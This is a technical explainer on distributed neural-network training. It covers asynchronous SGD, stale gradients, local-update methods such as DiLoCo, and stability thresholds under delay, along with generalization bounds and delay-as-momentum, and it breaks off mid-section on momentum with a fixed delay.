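# Do asynchronous and stale-gradient training methods change what models learn?

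## How training is divided among machines, and what would count as learning something different

Asynchronous methods train one neural network on many machines without making every machine wait for all the others. In some of these methods, a machine contributes a correction computed from an out-of-date copy of the network. In others, each machine trains its own copy for a while before the copies are merged. The best known of these for language models is DiLoCo, in which machines take many local steps before each shared update. In reinforcement learning, a model may also learn from samples that an older version of it produced. Engineers adopted these methods to save time or network traffic, but whether they produce the same model is less settled. *At Stability's Edge* (Giladi, Shpigel Nacson et al., 2019) found that existing theory dealt mainly with how fast asynchronous training converges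 and hardly at all with the solution it converges to.

### The synchronous baseline

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by way of a long list of numbers, its weights. The loss is a score of how badly the outputs fit the data. For any setting of the weights one can compute the gradient, the slope of the loss along every weight at once, and a gradient step moves the weights a short way downhill:

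w ← w − ηg

Here w stands for the weights, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset would take too much computation, so each step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) averages it over a small random sample, the mini-batch. Language models are mostly trained with AdamW, a refinement that gives each weight its own step size, but the work is divided among machines in the same way.

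In synchronous data-parallel training, every worker (one machine, or one cluster acting as a unit) holds the same weights. Each worker computes a gradient on its own data, waits for the average gradient over all workers, and then takes the same step as the others. As Chen, Pan and colleagues pointed out in *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD* (2017), this is ordinary SGD with a mini-batch that combines all the workers' mini-batches.

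The drawback of synchronous training is that every machine must wait for the slowest one. Chen and colleagues timed 100 worker machines at Google as they trained an image classifier. The 98th gradient arrived within two seconds in 80% of steps, but the 100th did so in only 30%. The longest wait was 310 seconds, and by the end of it 99 machines were idle.

### Two machines that stop waiting

Suppose worker A takes two seconds to compute a gradient, worker B takes five, and messages take no time. Under synchronous training, the shared weights change once every five seconds, and A is idle for three of those seconds. Ten seconds of training produces two updates from four gradients.

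Asynchronous SGD removes the idle time. A server holds the shared weights, applies each gradient the moment it arrives, and hands that worker the newest version. The same ten seconds now yield seven gradients. Some of them, however, belong to weights that no longer exist:

| Time | Arriving gradient | Version it was computed on | Version it changes | Staleness (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | A's first | 0 | 0 | 0 |
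| 4 s | A's second | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 s | B's first | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 s | A's third | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 s | A's fourth | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Staleness, or delay, is the number of updates made to the shared weights after a worker reads them and before the server applies that worker's gradient. It grows with the number of workers. If 40 equally fast machines take turns, each gradient arrives 39 updates late. In a real run with 40 machines, Chen and colleagues measured a mean staleness of 39.0 in the network's bottom layer and about 14.5 in its top layer. The layers differ because a worker reads the bottom layer's weights first and finishes that layer's gradient last.

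Another option is to use local updates, where A and B both start from the shared weights, take several steps on their own copies, and then average the copies. The number of local steps before each averaging is the synchronization interval, H. If H is 2, A finishes after four seconds and B after ten, so A still waits for B. Local updates reliably reduce the number of messages, but they don't necessarily reduce idle time.

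Each worker computes gradients on its own current copy of the weights, so no gradient is stale, but the copies drift apart. With H = 1 there is no drift, because the average of w − ηg_A and w − ηg_B is w − η(g_A + g_B)/2, which is the synchronous step. With H > 1, A computes its second gradient at w − ηg_A and B at w − ηg_B, and synchronous training would not evaluate a gradient at either point.

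The remaining variant has no shared copy of the weights. *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) studies a scheme in which each worker computes a gradient on its own weights, averages its weights with those of its neighbours in the network, and then subtracts its gradient from that average. Even with only A and B, the two sets of weights never quite match, because each worker subtracts its own latest gradient. On a ring of 100 machines, an update takes 50 rounds to reach the opposite side. The workers go through the rounds together, so the method is synchronous and its gradients are not stale in the sense above. It reduces traffic at the busiest machine, which exchanges data with only a few neighbours, and on slow networks Lian and colleagues measured speeds up to ten times those of a centralized scheme. They also proved that after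 enough steps it converges at the same rate as the centralized scheme.

These methods can be combined freely. A survey by Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, places them along a single trade-off, in which looser coordination reduces waiting but makes updates noisier and increases drift. Intermediate settings include letting workers run ahead of one another up to a fixed lag.

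### Where the methods came from, and why they came back

Modern work on asynchronous training began on a single computer. In *HOGWILD!*, Niu, Recht and colleagues (2011) let several processors read and write the same weights in shared memory without the locks that normally keep them from overwriting one another. They proved that this barely slows convergence when each example touches only a few of the weights, the problem is convex (every local minimum is a global minimum), and the lag between reading the weights and updating them is small compared with the fourth root of the number of weights. Deep networks do not meet the first two conditions.

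Google tried asynchronous training on deep networks with DistBelief, a system that Dean, Corrado and colleagues (2012) ran on clusters of thousands of machines in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*. Many copies of a network fetched weights from a central store, the parameter server, and sent back gradients without waiting for one another. If a machine failed, the others carried on. Dean and colleagues admitted that there was "little theoretical grounding for the safety of these operations" in such networks, but they found that the method worked remarkably well, especially if a single copy trained alone for a while before the others joined. By 2014 Li, Andersen and colleagues, in *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with the Parameter Server*, had turned the parameter server into a general tool that let the designer choose how much lag to allow. They had a practical reason to care about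 failures, since about a quarter of the jobs that used around 10,000 machine-hours at one large internet company did not finish.

The best-known local-update method, federated averaging, was designed for mobile phones, where the data is private and the connection slow. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method, in which phones train on their own data and a server averages the resulting weights. It needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than synchronous SGD. One of the paper's side experiments shows why workers have to start each round from shared weights. Averaging two digit-recognition networks gave a bad result when they had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same random weights, the averaged network performed better than either original.

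Inside data centres, meanwhile, practice had shifted toward synchronous training. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a small digit classifier had an error of 0.36% without staleness, 0.47% at an average staleness of 20, and 0.79% at 50. Training became unstable once average staleness passed about 15. Their synchronous alternative avoided waiting for slow machines by starting a few more workers than needed, using the first gradients to arrive and discarding the rest. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition task, this scheme beat the asynchronous one by about half a percentage point of test precision. It finished 18 hours earlier with 212 workers, but three hours later with 53. McMahan and colleagues already treated synchronous SGD as the state of the art for data centres, and in 2025 Charles, Teston and colleagues, in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*,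 still called data-parallel training the default for large language models.

Larger training runs have since reopened the question of whether to train synchronously. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, but still kept more than 90% of the time productive. For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, put the interval between failures at 18 minutes and a synchronous restart at 10, which leaves 44% of the time for training. Their method lets a failed group of machines drop out and rejoin later while the healthy groups go on exchanging gradients at every step. This raises the figure to 80% without using asynchronous SGD. In simulations with up to 2.4 million chips, the Decoupled DiLoCo Team at Google (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient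 Distributed Pre-training*, found further gains from separating the workers more.

Electricity needs are also a reason to spread training over several sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if trends hold, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors. Few places can supply that much power to one site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that OpenAI and Google had already spread the training of GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 over several data centres. This is distributed training, with one owner and several sites. It does not strictly require looser methods either. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* judged a 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites feasible with data parallelism and enough fibre.

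Decentralized training projects, which have many independent contributors, synchronize rarely and compress what they send because home internet connections are slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that exchanging full gradients at every step, at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, would stretch the training of a 671-billion-parameter model to about 5,000 years. At the end of 2025, the largest decentralized runs had used roughly a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models.

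### Solutions, and what sets them apart

A large network can fit its training data in many ways. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to reach some of these solutions rather than others that fit equally well. It comes from how the method updates the network's weights, not from an explicit term in the loss.

The learning rate gives the simplest example. Near a minimum, along a direction in which the loss has curvature a, the gradient at distance x from the bottom is ax, so one step with learning rate η takes x to (1 − ηa)x. If ηa is greater than 2, each step ends farther from the bottom than it began, and the weights leave the minimum. With a learning rate of 0.1, plain gradient descent therefore cannot settle at a minimum where the curvature in any direction is above 20. The largest curvature at a point, the top eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian), is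 called the sharpness, and a flat minimum has low sharpness. Delay enters the same calculation, so it could change which solution training reaches as well as how fast it gets there.

Generalization is performance on data that the model has not seen. Sharpness and error on new data are separate measurements that need not agree, although many researchers expect flat minima to generalize better. The generalization gap usually means the difference between error on new data and error on training data, but Giladi and colleagues use the phrase to mean how much worse an asynchronously trained network does on new data than a synchronously trained one.

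Two language models with the same pretraining loss are not necessarily equivalent. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) compared models whose pretraining loss was practically the same and found that they performed differently on downstream tasks. Models saved later in a run, after the loss had stopped falling, tended to do better. The architecture and loss were the same, which leaves the path of training as the explanation. The experiments did not involve asynchronous methods.

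### Four questions and the controls they need

"Does asynchronous training change what a model learns?" runs together four questions that can have different answers:

1. Does the method train more slowly?
2. Does it end at a higher loss?
3. Does it reach a different solution at equal loss?
4. Does that solution behave differently?

Faster training can easily produce a worse final model, even within one method. Chen and colleagues trained the same image classifier synchronously at several learning rates. The lowest converged after about 53,000 steps at 77.29% test precision, while the highest took about 77,000 steps and reached 78.17%, so stopping the comparison early would have favored the worse model. Sometimes the methods don't differ in speed either. *Do We Need Asynchronous SGD?* (2026) reports that synchronous and asynchronous training made about the same progress per hour on a small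 language model with four workers.

A higher final loss may mean only that a run needed more training, or the gap may persist with further training. In tests on a 360-million-parameter language model with gradients one step old, *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier for Large-Scale Asynchronous Pipeline Parallel* (2026) found that returning to synchronous training near the end did little to close the remaining gap. Different weights don't by themselves show that two runs reached different solutions, because reordering the units inside a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function they compute. Showing that the solutions differ requires comparing a property that matters, such as sharpness or error on new data, and any claim that the models behave differently should rest on a test of behaviour.

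Much of the disagreement in this literature comes from how experiments are controlled, and the most common mistakes are in tuning. Each method has its own best learning rate. Chen and colleagues could use much larger learning rates with synchronous training and had to lower them once staleness reached 20, so a stale run at the synchronous setting looks worse than it would if tuned separately. To compare DiLoCo with data-parallel training, Charles and colleagues searched over learning rates and batch sizes separately for each method, widening the search until the best value no longer lay at its edge. They also ran DiLoCo with a single worker, which keeps its extra optimizer but removes the distribution. The single-worker run reached a loss 0.1 to 0.4% below that of data-parallel training at every model size they tuned, whereas eight workers ended 1.1% above it at 2.4 billion parameters. So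 some of DiLoCo's effect comes from its extra optimizer, and without the single-worker run that part would have been attributed to distribution.

Equal compute means that models of equal size process the same amount of data. Counting updates is a poor measure of compute because one synchronous step on 100 workers processes 100 mini-batches, while one asynchronous update processes only one. Training time is suitable only for comparing speed, since it also depends on the hardware. For example, Dean and colleagues reported that DistBelief trained a speech model in under a tenth of the time a GPU took, but they were comparing a cluster of machines with a single GPU.

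For the questions about solutions and behaviour, the decisive control is a matched-loss comparison, which compares models at the same pretraining loss. Without it, a model that is only less trained can look like one that learned something different. But if the methods differ in efficiency, the less efficient one has to train longer to reach the same loss, so the comparison can't also match compute. The 2022 experiments suggest that this extra training can improve a model even when its loss stays the same. A careful study would report comparisons at both matched loss and matched compute, and a difference that appears in only one of them deserves suspicion.

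Two runs of the same method from different random seeds end with different weights, as the failed average of two digit classifiers showed, so a single run of each method cannot separate the method's effect from chance. Giladi and colleagues repeated each setting four times and reported the spread, but many experiments with large language models, where one run can cost millions of dollars, have no repeats. Asynchronous runs need repeats even more than synchronous ones do, because the order in which gradients arrive depends on the computer network and on whatever else the machines are doing, so two runs with the same seed can still differ.

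## How delayed gradients change which solutions training can reach

A late gradient can push the weights out of a minimum where synchronous training would have settled. Giladi and colleagues worked out exactly when this happens. Plain gradient descent cannot settle in a minimum where the learning rate times the curvature, ηa, is greater than 2, and they showed that delay lowers this limit.

### The delayed step near a minimum

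If every gradient is τ updates old when the server applies it, the weights follow

w(t+1) = w(t) − η g(w(t−τ))

where t counts updates and g(w(t−τ)) is the gradient at the weights of τ updates ago. Close to a minimum, the gradient is roughly the Hessian H times the distance from the minimum, and replacing the true gradient with this product is called linearization. Each mini-batch also adds random noise, which averages out to zero at the minimum. Giladi and colleagues therefore track the expected distance s instead of any single run:

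s(t+1) = s(t) − ηH s(t−τ)

This equation covers all the weights at once, but along the eigenvectors of the Hessian it separates into independent equations, one for each direction, each with its own curvature. As the learning rate rises, the direction with the largest curvature becomes unstable first. It is therefore enough to follow the distance x along that direction, where the curvature is the sharpness a:

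x(t+1) = x(t) − ηa x(t−τ)

Delay can make training diverge at a learning rate that would otherwise converge. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, ηa is 1.5. Without delay, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so x runs 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and settles quickly. With a delay of one update, and x starting at 1 for two steps, the sequence is 1, 1, −0.5, −2, −1.25, 1.75, 3.63. The swings keep growing because, after x crosses the minimum, the next update still uses a gradient from the side x came from, which pushes x farther out.

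To find the limit for any delay, Giladi and colleagues look for solutions in which every step multiplies x by the same number z, so that x(t) = z^t. Putting this into the equation and dividing out the common factor gives the characteristic equation:

z^(τ+1) − z^τ + ηa = 0

The equation has τ + 1 solutions, most of them complex numbers, which correspond to oscillations. Every path of x is a weighted sum of powers of these solutions, so x shrinks to zero from any starting point only if all the solutions have a magnitude below 1. With τ = 0, the only solution is z = 1 − ηa, which gives the familiar limit of 2 on ηa.

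As ηa grows from a small value, stability ends when the largest solution reaches magnitude 1. A number of magnitude 1 has the form cos θ + i sin θ. The real and imaginary parts of the equation must each be zero, which gives two conditions:

sin((τ+1)θ) = sin(τθ)

ηa = cos(τθ) − cos((τ+1)θ)

Two different angles between 0 and π have the same sine only if they add up to π, so the smallest angle that meets the sine condition is θ = π/(2τ+1). Larger angles give values of ηa that are either higher or negative, so they don't matter. Substituting the smallest angle into the cosine condition gives the threshold:

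ηa = 2 sin(π/(4τ+2))

(The last line of the proof in the paper's appendix omits the factor of 2. The main text includes it, and without it the formula would not give 2 at τ = 0.) Exactly at the threshold, x oscillates forever, completing one cycle every 4τ + 2 updates, or every 130 updates at a delay of 32.

The table applies the formula to a learning rate of 0.1, at which synchronous training can reach minima with curvature up to 20.

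| Delay (τ) | Limit on ηa | Sharpest reachable minimum at η = 0.1 | Highest learning rate that keeps curvature 20 reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 3.5 | 0.017 |
| 32 | 0.048 | 0.48 | 0.0024 |

### Why the learning rate has to shrink with the delay

The last column of the table turns the result into a rule for tuning. The sine of a small angle is nearly the angle itself, so for any delay of at least 1 the threshold is close to ηa = π/(2τ+1). If synchronous training used a learning rate η₀, then delayed training can reach the same minima with

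η ≈ πη₀/(4τ+2)

The learning rate must be inversely proportional to the delay, which fits the smaller learning rates that Chen and colleagues needed for runs with stale gradients.

Most of the drop from 20 to 0.48 comes from the larger number of updates. If 33 equally fast workers take turns, the delay is 32, and the server makes 33 updates in the time synchronous training needs for one. With the same learning rate, the weights therefore move about 33 times as far per round. Dividing the learning rate by 33 removes that difference. The formula then gives a sharpness of about 16 for the sharpest reachable minimum, compared with 20 for synchronous training, so the delay itself lowers the limit by about a fifth.

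Real delays vary from one gradient to the next. Giladi and colleagues solved the equation numerically for delays drawn from a uniform distribution and from a bell curve, and in both cases the highest stable learning rate was inversely proportional to the average delay. Varying the delay also made little difference when training on ImageNet, where the error was 25.4% with a constant delay and 25.3% with delays drawn from a bell curve.

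### Experiments with delay

In the most direct test, Giladi and colleagues trained VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained without delay for 10,000 epochs (passes through the data), until the network converged. Then they introduced a delay, set a new learning rate, continued training and counted the epochs until the network left its minimum. They simulated the delay on one system by keeping several copies of the weights and using them in rotation.

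For each delay τ, the network stayed at its minimum when the learning rate was below a threshold. Above that threshold it left, and it left sooner at higher learning rates. The threshold was close to 0.8/τ, where 0.8 was the baseline learning rate, and its inverse rose linearly with the delay, as the theory predicts. The size of the threshold is also plausible, because it corresponds to a curvature of about 2, and a minimum that is stable at a learning rate of 0.8 without delay can have a curvature of at most 2.5.

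This experiment confirms that delay can make a particular minimum unstable, but it does not show whether networks trained with delay from the start reach worse solutions. To test this, the team trained VGG-11 from scratch for about 6,000 epochs at many combinations of delay and learning rate, with four runs of each. At every delay, the error on held-out images was lowest at a learning rate slightly below the stability threshold. As longer delays lowered that threshold, the best learning rate fell too.

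They also trained a small convolutional network on the MNIST handwritten digits with a delay of 32. After 2,000 epochs, runs with learning rates above 0.05 had not converged. Runs with somewhat lower rates converged but had higher error on held-out digits than a synchronous run with the same combined batch size. The error fell to the synchronous level only when they reduced the learning rate roughly in proportion to 1/τ. A rate of 0.01 worked best at every stage of training they checked. Since the runs were near full convergence, slow training probably doesn't explain the higher error. The combination of delay and learning rate had changed the solution, and retuning the learning rate removed most or all of the extra error.

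Few people can train for thousands of epochs, so the team also compared networks on ordinary training budgets. In the results below, the synchronous runs used large batches and the delayed runs had a delay of 32. The figures are percent accuracy on held-out images.

| Network and dataset | Synchronous | Delayed, no correction | Delayed, learning rate scaled by 1/τ | Scaled, with 30% more epochs |
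|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 90.42 | 10.0 | 88.57 | 91.65 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 84.55 | 10.0 | 61.41 | 84.74 |
| C3, CIFAR-100 | 57.89 | 1.0 | 54.02 | 58.94 |
| Wide ResNet-16-4, CIFAR-100 | 72.85 | 17.8 | 70.35 | 73.81 |

Without a correction, three of the four networks did no better than guessing (10% with ten classes, 1% with a hundred). With the scaled learning rate all four learned, but they trailed the synchronous runs at equal compute, VGG-11 by 23 points. Another 30% of training erased the deficit in every case, so slower training caused much of it. The last column doesn't show an advantage for delay, because the synchronous runs got no extra epochs. Synchronous runs with small batches beat everything in the table, with 92.87% for ResNet-44 and 89.8% for VGG-11.

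The correction was less successful on ImageNet. With 32 simulated workers, a ResNet-50 trained synchronously had an error of 23.8%, while the delayed version had 28.13% with the scaled learning rate. Momentum makes delayed training even less stable, and turning it off as well lowered the error to 25.49%. It is unclear from these runs whether longer training would have closed the remaining gap of 1.69 points. Training failed to converge with a gentler correction, which divided the learning rate by the square root of the delay.

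### Flatter minima, yet worse test error

In the MNIST experiment, delay raised the error on new data. This is puzzling because, at a fixed learning rate, delay excludes the sharpest minima and leaves only the flatter ones. If flat minima do generalize better, delay should have lowered the error.

Part of the answer is that the threshold only determines where training can stay. Many minima lie below it, good and bad, and the formula doesn't predict which one a run will find. After delay drove the converged VGG-11 networks out of their minimum, they settled in a new one where the error on held-out images was as low as before. Networks trained from scratch with the same delay and learning rate typically did worse. So some good minima were flat enough for training to stay in, but runs that started from random weights tended not to reach them.

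Giladi and colleagues conclude that the whole path of training matters. They suggest that a network that leaves a good minimum probably finds another good one nearby, while a network trained with delay from the start may move early on into a different region, where the minima are worse. This explanation is reasonable, and it would help to explain why DistBelief benefited from training one copy alone at first, but it remains a conjecture. The team did not measure the sharpness of the solutions that the delayed runs reached from scratch. They also did not introduce the delay at different points early in training, which would have shown when it starts to lead the network to a different region.

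The expectation about flatness may be wrong, since a flat minimum can still classify new images badly. Stale information also does not necessarily undermine a search for flat minima. Sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for such minima to improve generalization, computes each gradient at a point slightly uphill from the current weights. In *Asynchronous Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Fast and Accurate Deep Learning*, Jo, Lim and Lee (2025) chose that point with a gradient one step old. Their method reached 92.60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.53% for the original method, but it still used a fresh gradient to update the weights.

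The derivation applies only near a minimum, where linearization is accurate, and most of training takes place elsewhere. It also describes only the average position over runs, which can converge to the minimum while individual runs still scatter widely around it, especially near the threshold, where disturbances die out slowly. A formula that included the noise could give a lower practical limit. All the experiments used simulated delays and image classifiers that are small by current standards, so it is unclear how well the numbers carry over to language models trained with AdamW. The numbers also don't carry over directly to local-update methods, where no gradient is stale and any effect on flatness must come from the local steps and the averaging.

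### Replacing one training example

A separate body of theory finds that delay reduces the generalization gap, which is error on new data minus error on training data. This appears to contradict the result of Giladi and colleagues, but they compared error on new data, not the gap.

The main tool is algorithmic stability. A training method is stable in this sense if replacing one of the n training examples and retraining from the same starting weights hardly changes the resulting model. This is unrelated to the stability of a minimum.

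A limit on how far the two models can differ also limits the generalization gap. Suppose one training set contains a photograph of a frog where the other has a truck. Only the first model has trained on the frog, so the difference between the two models' losses on the frog is a difference between seen and unseen data. Averaged over all n positions and over random draws of the data, this difference is exactly the generalization gap.

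Regatti, Tendolkar and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to asynchronous SGD in *Distributed SGD Generalizes Well Under Asynchrony*. They assume that no gradient is larger than a constant L and that the loss is β-smooth, so gradients change at most β times as fast as the weights. The loss need not be convex, so the result can apply to neural networks. The proof tracks the distance between the two runs' weights. The replaced example creates a small difference whenever training draws it, which happens rarely if n is large. Once the weights differ, the gradients differ too, and each update can multiply the distance by up to 1 + ηβ(τ+1), where τ is the longest delay.

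If the learning rate at update t is at most c/(t+3), these factors multiply over T updates to give an upper bound on the gap:

2L²(T+3)^(βc(τ+1)) / (nβ(τ+1))

The delay appears in the exponent, so the bound grows very quickly as the delay increases. With βc = 0.1 and 10,000 updates, the delay-dependent part of the formula is about 2.5 without delay, 1,000 at a delay of 9 and 480 billion at a delay of 32. Dividing the last figure by 50,000 training examples still leaves almost ten million, so the bound rules out nothing unless the other constants are tiny.

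The optimistic claim in the title depends on the learning rate. If c shrinks in proportion to 1/(τ+1), the exponent stays constant and the bound falls as the delay grows. For losses between 0 and 1, the paper also gives a second bound, which grows much more slowly and whose exponent on T stays below one at any delay. Later papers generally quote the first bound.

Regatti and colleagues trained a VGG-style network on CIFAR-10 with eight workers. With long delays, the gap between training and test performance was small early on, because the network had not yet learned much about the training data, but it later grew quickly. With short delays, the network began to overfit sooner but performed better in the end.

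### Bounds that shrink as the delay grows

In *Towards Understanding the Generalizability of Delayed Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) called the 2019 bound pessimistic and derived a smaller one for quadratic losses, which have the same curvature everywhere. For T training steps, a delay of τ steps and n training examples, the new bound is (T−τ)/(nτ), up to constants and logarithms, so it shrinks as the delay grows. If the loss also curves upward in every direction, the bound becomes 1/n and no longer depends on the number of training steps.

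The bound requires a learning rate of at most 1/(20μ(τ+1)), where μ is an upper limit on the curvature. For long delays, that is about a thirtieth of the highest learning rate that Giladi and colleagues' threshold allows. The small learning rate also accounts for the apparent benefit of delay, because the factor of 1/τ comes from taking smaller steps. For ordinary SGD on convex problems, the standard bound is proportional to the sum of all the learning rates divided by n, so T updates at a learning rate of order 1/τ give a bound of order T/(nτ) even without delay.

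*Stability and Generalization of Asynchronous SGD* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to general convex losses. It measures stability by the squared distance between the two models, averaged over the choice of replaced example, following *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Lei and Ying, 2020). This measure avoids the constant L, but Deng, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their other assumptions, a smooth loss and weights confined to a bounded region, already imply a limit on the gradients.

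Convexity matters because of what an ordinary gradient step does to two nearby models. On a smooth convex loss, if the learning rate isn't too high, the step never moves them farther apart. A delayed step can, but the proof shows that the extra separation is small, of the order of the current learning rate times the sum of the learning rates during the delay. With a learning rate of c/(τ√T), these contributions add up to c²/τ over the whole run. If training makes about as many updates as there are examples, and some model fits the data perfectly, the gap is at most of order

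1/τ + 1/√T

Here too the bound falls as the delay grows, but delay also introduces the 1/τ term, which is absent when there is no delay and does not shrink with more data. At a learning rate of c/√T, with no adjustment for delay, the same calculation gives c²τ, which grows with the delay. The bound therefore supports taking smaller steps when gradients are stale, but it is not a reason to prefer stale gradients to fresh ones.

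Deng and colleagues also bound the excess error, which is the loss on new data minus the lowest loss any model could achieve. This quantity is more useful because a model cannot do well on it by learning nothing. Under the same conditions, and if gradients are bounded, the excess error is at most of order 1/τ plus a term that shrinks with the number of examples. The bound requires the average delay to be no more than roughly the fourth root of the number of updates, or about 10 in a run of 10,000. Deng and colleagues note that for neural networks, whose losses are not convex, their method would give an exponential bound much like that of 2019.

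The latest of these results is *Sharper Generalization Guarantees for Asynchronous SGD* (ICML 2026). It also concerns excess error, but it relaxes the assumptions further and finds that the bias from asynchronous updates has only a limited effect. In some cases, asynchronous SGD does as well as standard training. A randomized variant also performs well when the training data come from several different distributions, as they often do when each worker has its own data.

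| Work | Main assumptions | Result, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Regatti and colleagues, 2019 | Bounded gradients, smooth loss, not necessarily convex; learning rate falling as c/(t+3) | Gap at most T^(βc(τ+1)) / (n(τ+1)) |
| Deng and colleagues, 2023 | Quadratic loss; learning rate of order 1/τ | Gap at most (T−τ)/(nτ) |
| Deng and colleagues, 2024 | Smooth convex loss, weights in a bounded region, a perfect fit possible; learning rate of order 1/(τ√T) | Gap at most 1/τ + 1/√T |
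| *Sharper Generalization Guarantees for Asynchronous SGD*, 2026 | Conditions on gradients, smoothness and identical data relaxed | Limited effect on excess error; equal to standard training in certain cases |

Training without a central server has received less attention. *Unveiling High-Probability Generalization in Decentralized SGD* (2026) does not explicitly analyse asynchronous training, but says its method would extend to it with weaker bounds.

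The experiments in the 2023 and 2024 papers agree with the direction of the bounds. The 2024 experiments simulated 16 workers and trained a linear model, a ResNet-18 image classifier and the language model BERT, which was trained to classify the sentiment of sentences. In all three, the gap was smaller at longer delays. But the learning rate was 0.1/τ and every run had the same number of updates, so a model with a delay of 32 took steps an eighth the size of those at a delay of 4. A model that has moved less has usually fitted its training data less closely, which makes its gap smaller.

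This cannot be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appeared at a constant learning rate of 0.01. The authors say their theory does not account for it. The pattern could arise because delay slows learning, as Regatti and colleagues observed, or because delay actually reduces overfitting. Comparing the models at equal training loss would help distinguish these explanations. The shortest delay in these plots is 4, so they don't include a synchronous run either and can't show whether some delay is better than none.

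### Why a bound on the gap does not make two methods equivalent

Synchronous and asynchronous training can have the same upper bound on the generalization gap but different actual gaps. If the bound is 5% for both, one might have a gap of 4% and the other 1%. For the same reason, a method with a smaller upper bound does not necessarily have a smaller gap in practice. *Stability of SGD* (2021) examined how tight such bounds are for ordinary SGD by constructing cases with poor stability. These are worst cases, and the paper left lower bounds that depend on the actual data as an open problem.

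Knowing the exact gap between training error and error on new data would not tell us how accurate a model is. A model with 40% error on its training data and 41% on new data has a gap of one point, while a model with no training error and 8% on new data has a gap of eight points but is far more useful. Delay can therefore shrink the gap in one set of experiments and raise the error on new data in another without contradiction. Bounds on excess error avoid this problem, but they still cover only average loss on data like the training data, and two models with the same average can handle unusual inputs very differently.

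Algorithmic stability also compares a method only with itself, on two datasets that differ in one example. Finding out whether asynchronous training learns something different requires comparing two methods on the same dataset. Even if both are perfectly stable, one could always arrive at a different model from the other. The models could differ even with equal test error, since two classifiers that each get 5% of new images wrong can disagree on as many as 10% of them.

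## Momentum, Adam and corrections for delay

In plain SGD, each step depends on a single gradient. Most optimizers use momentum, which combines the newest gradient with a running average of earlier ones. Both momentum and delay bring old gradients into the current step, so a delay that barely affects one optimizer can ruin training with another.

In its basic form, momentum repeats a fraction m of the previous step and adds a new gradient step:

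w(t+1) − w(t) = m[w(t) − w(t−1)] − ηg(w(t))

In a long, narrow valley of the loss, gradients across the valley keep changing sign and largely cancel, while gradients along it add up. The usual choice is m = 0.9.

### Asynchrony as extra momentum

Mitliagkas, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchrony begets Momentum, with an Application to Deep Learning*, showed that random delays can act like momentum even when the optimizer has none. Suppose that staleness is random and independent of the training examples, and that a gradient is l updates old with probability q_l. The average update is then

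E[w(t+1) − w(t)] = −η Σ q_l E[g(w(t−l))]

To find these probabilities, the paper assumes M equally fast workers whose computing times are memoryless, meaning that the time a worker has already spent on a gradient doesn't affect how soon it will finish. After a worker reads the weights, the next gradient to arrive is equally likely to come from any of the M workers. If it comes from another worker, which happens with probability m = 1 − 1/M, the staleness grows by one and the same odds apply to the next arrival. The probability that a gradient has staleness l is therefore q_l = (1−m)m^l.

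The sum now splits into two parts. The newest gradient has weight 1−m, and all the older ones together equal m times the same sum one update earlier, which is the previous average step. Therefore

E[w(t+1) − w(t)] = m E[w(t) − w(t−1)] − (1−m)η E[g(w(t))]

This is the momentum formula with a smaller learning rate. The implied momentum is 0.5 with two workers, 0.75 with four, 0.9 with ten and 0.99 with a hundred. If a network trains best with a total momentum of about 0.9, ten workers already provide that much, so also setting the optimizer's momentum to 0.9 gives too much.

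The result describes the average over many runs, and that average can converge even when the individual runs diverge. Suppose there are two workers and a minimum where ηa, the learning rate times the curvature, is 3. The averaged equation converges, since it is stable for ηa up to 6. But half of the updates use a fresh gradient, and each of these multiplies the distance from the minimum by −2, so the mean squared distance at least doubles with every update. The result also depends on how the delays are distributed. If every gradient is exactly τ updates old, the average step contains one old gradient instead of a mixture whose weights decline with age, and no momentum term appears.

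In experiments on CIFAR and ImageNet, Mitliagkas and colleagues divided eight GPU machines into one to eight groups. Machines within a group worked synchronously, while the groups ran asynchronously. For each grouping, they searched for the learning rate and momentum that reached a target loss in the fewest steps. The best momentum fell as the number of groups rose, as the theory predicts. With 16 groups on CIFAR, tuning the momentum cut the number of steps by a factor of about 2.5 compared with the standard 0.9. Allowing negative values, which undo part of the previous step, cut it by another factor of two. On ImageNet, tuned runs with up to eight groups needed no more steps than synchronous training, although they started from a network already trained for 4,000 steps. The experiments support the direction of the effect more than the exact formula, and they measured speed, not which solution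 the network reached.

### Momentum when the delay is fixed

Giladi and colleagues also recommended turning momentum off at long delays, but for a different reason. They assumed a fixed delay and wrote momentum as a velocity v, which the server adds to the weights at each update:

v(t+1) = m v(t) − η(1−m) g(w(t−τ))

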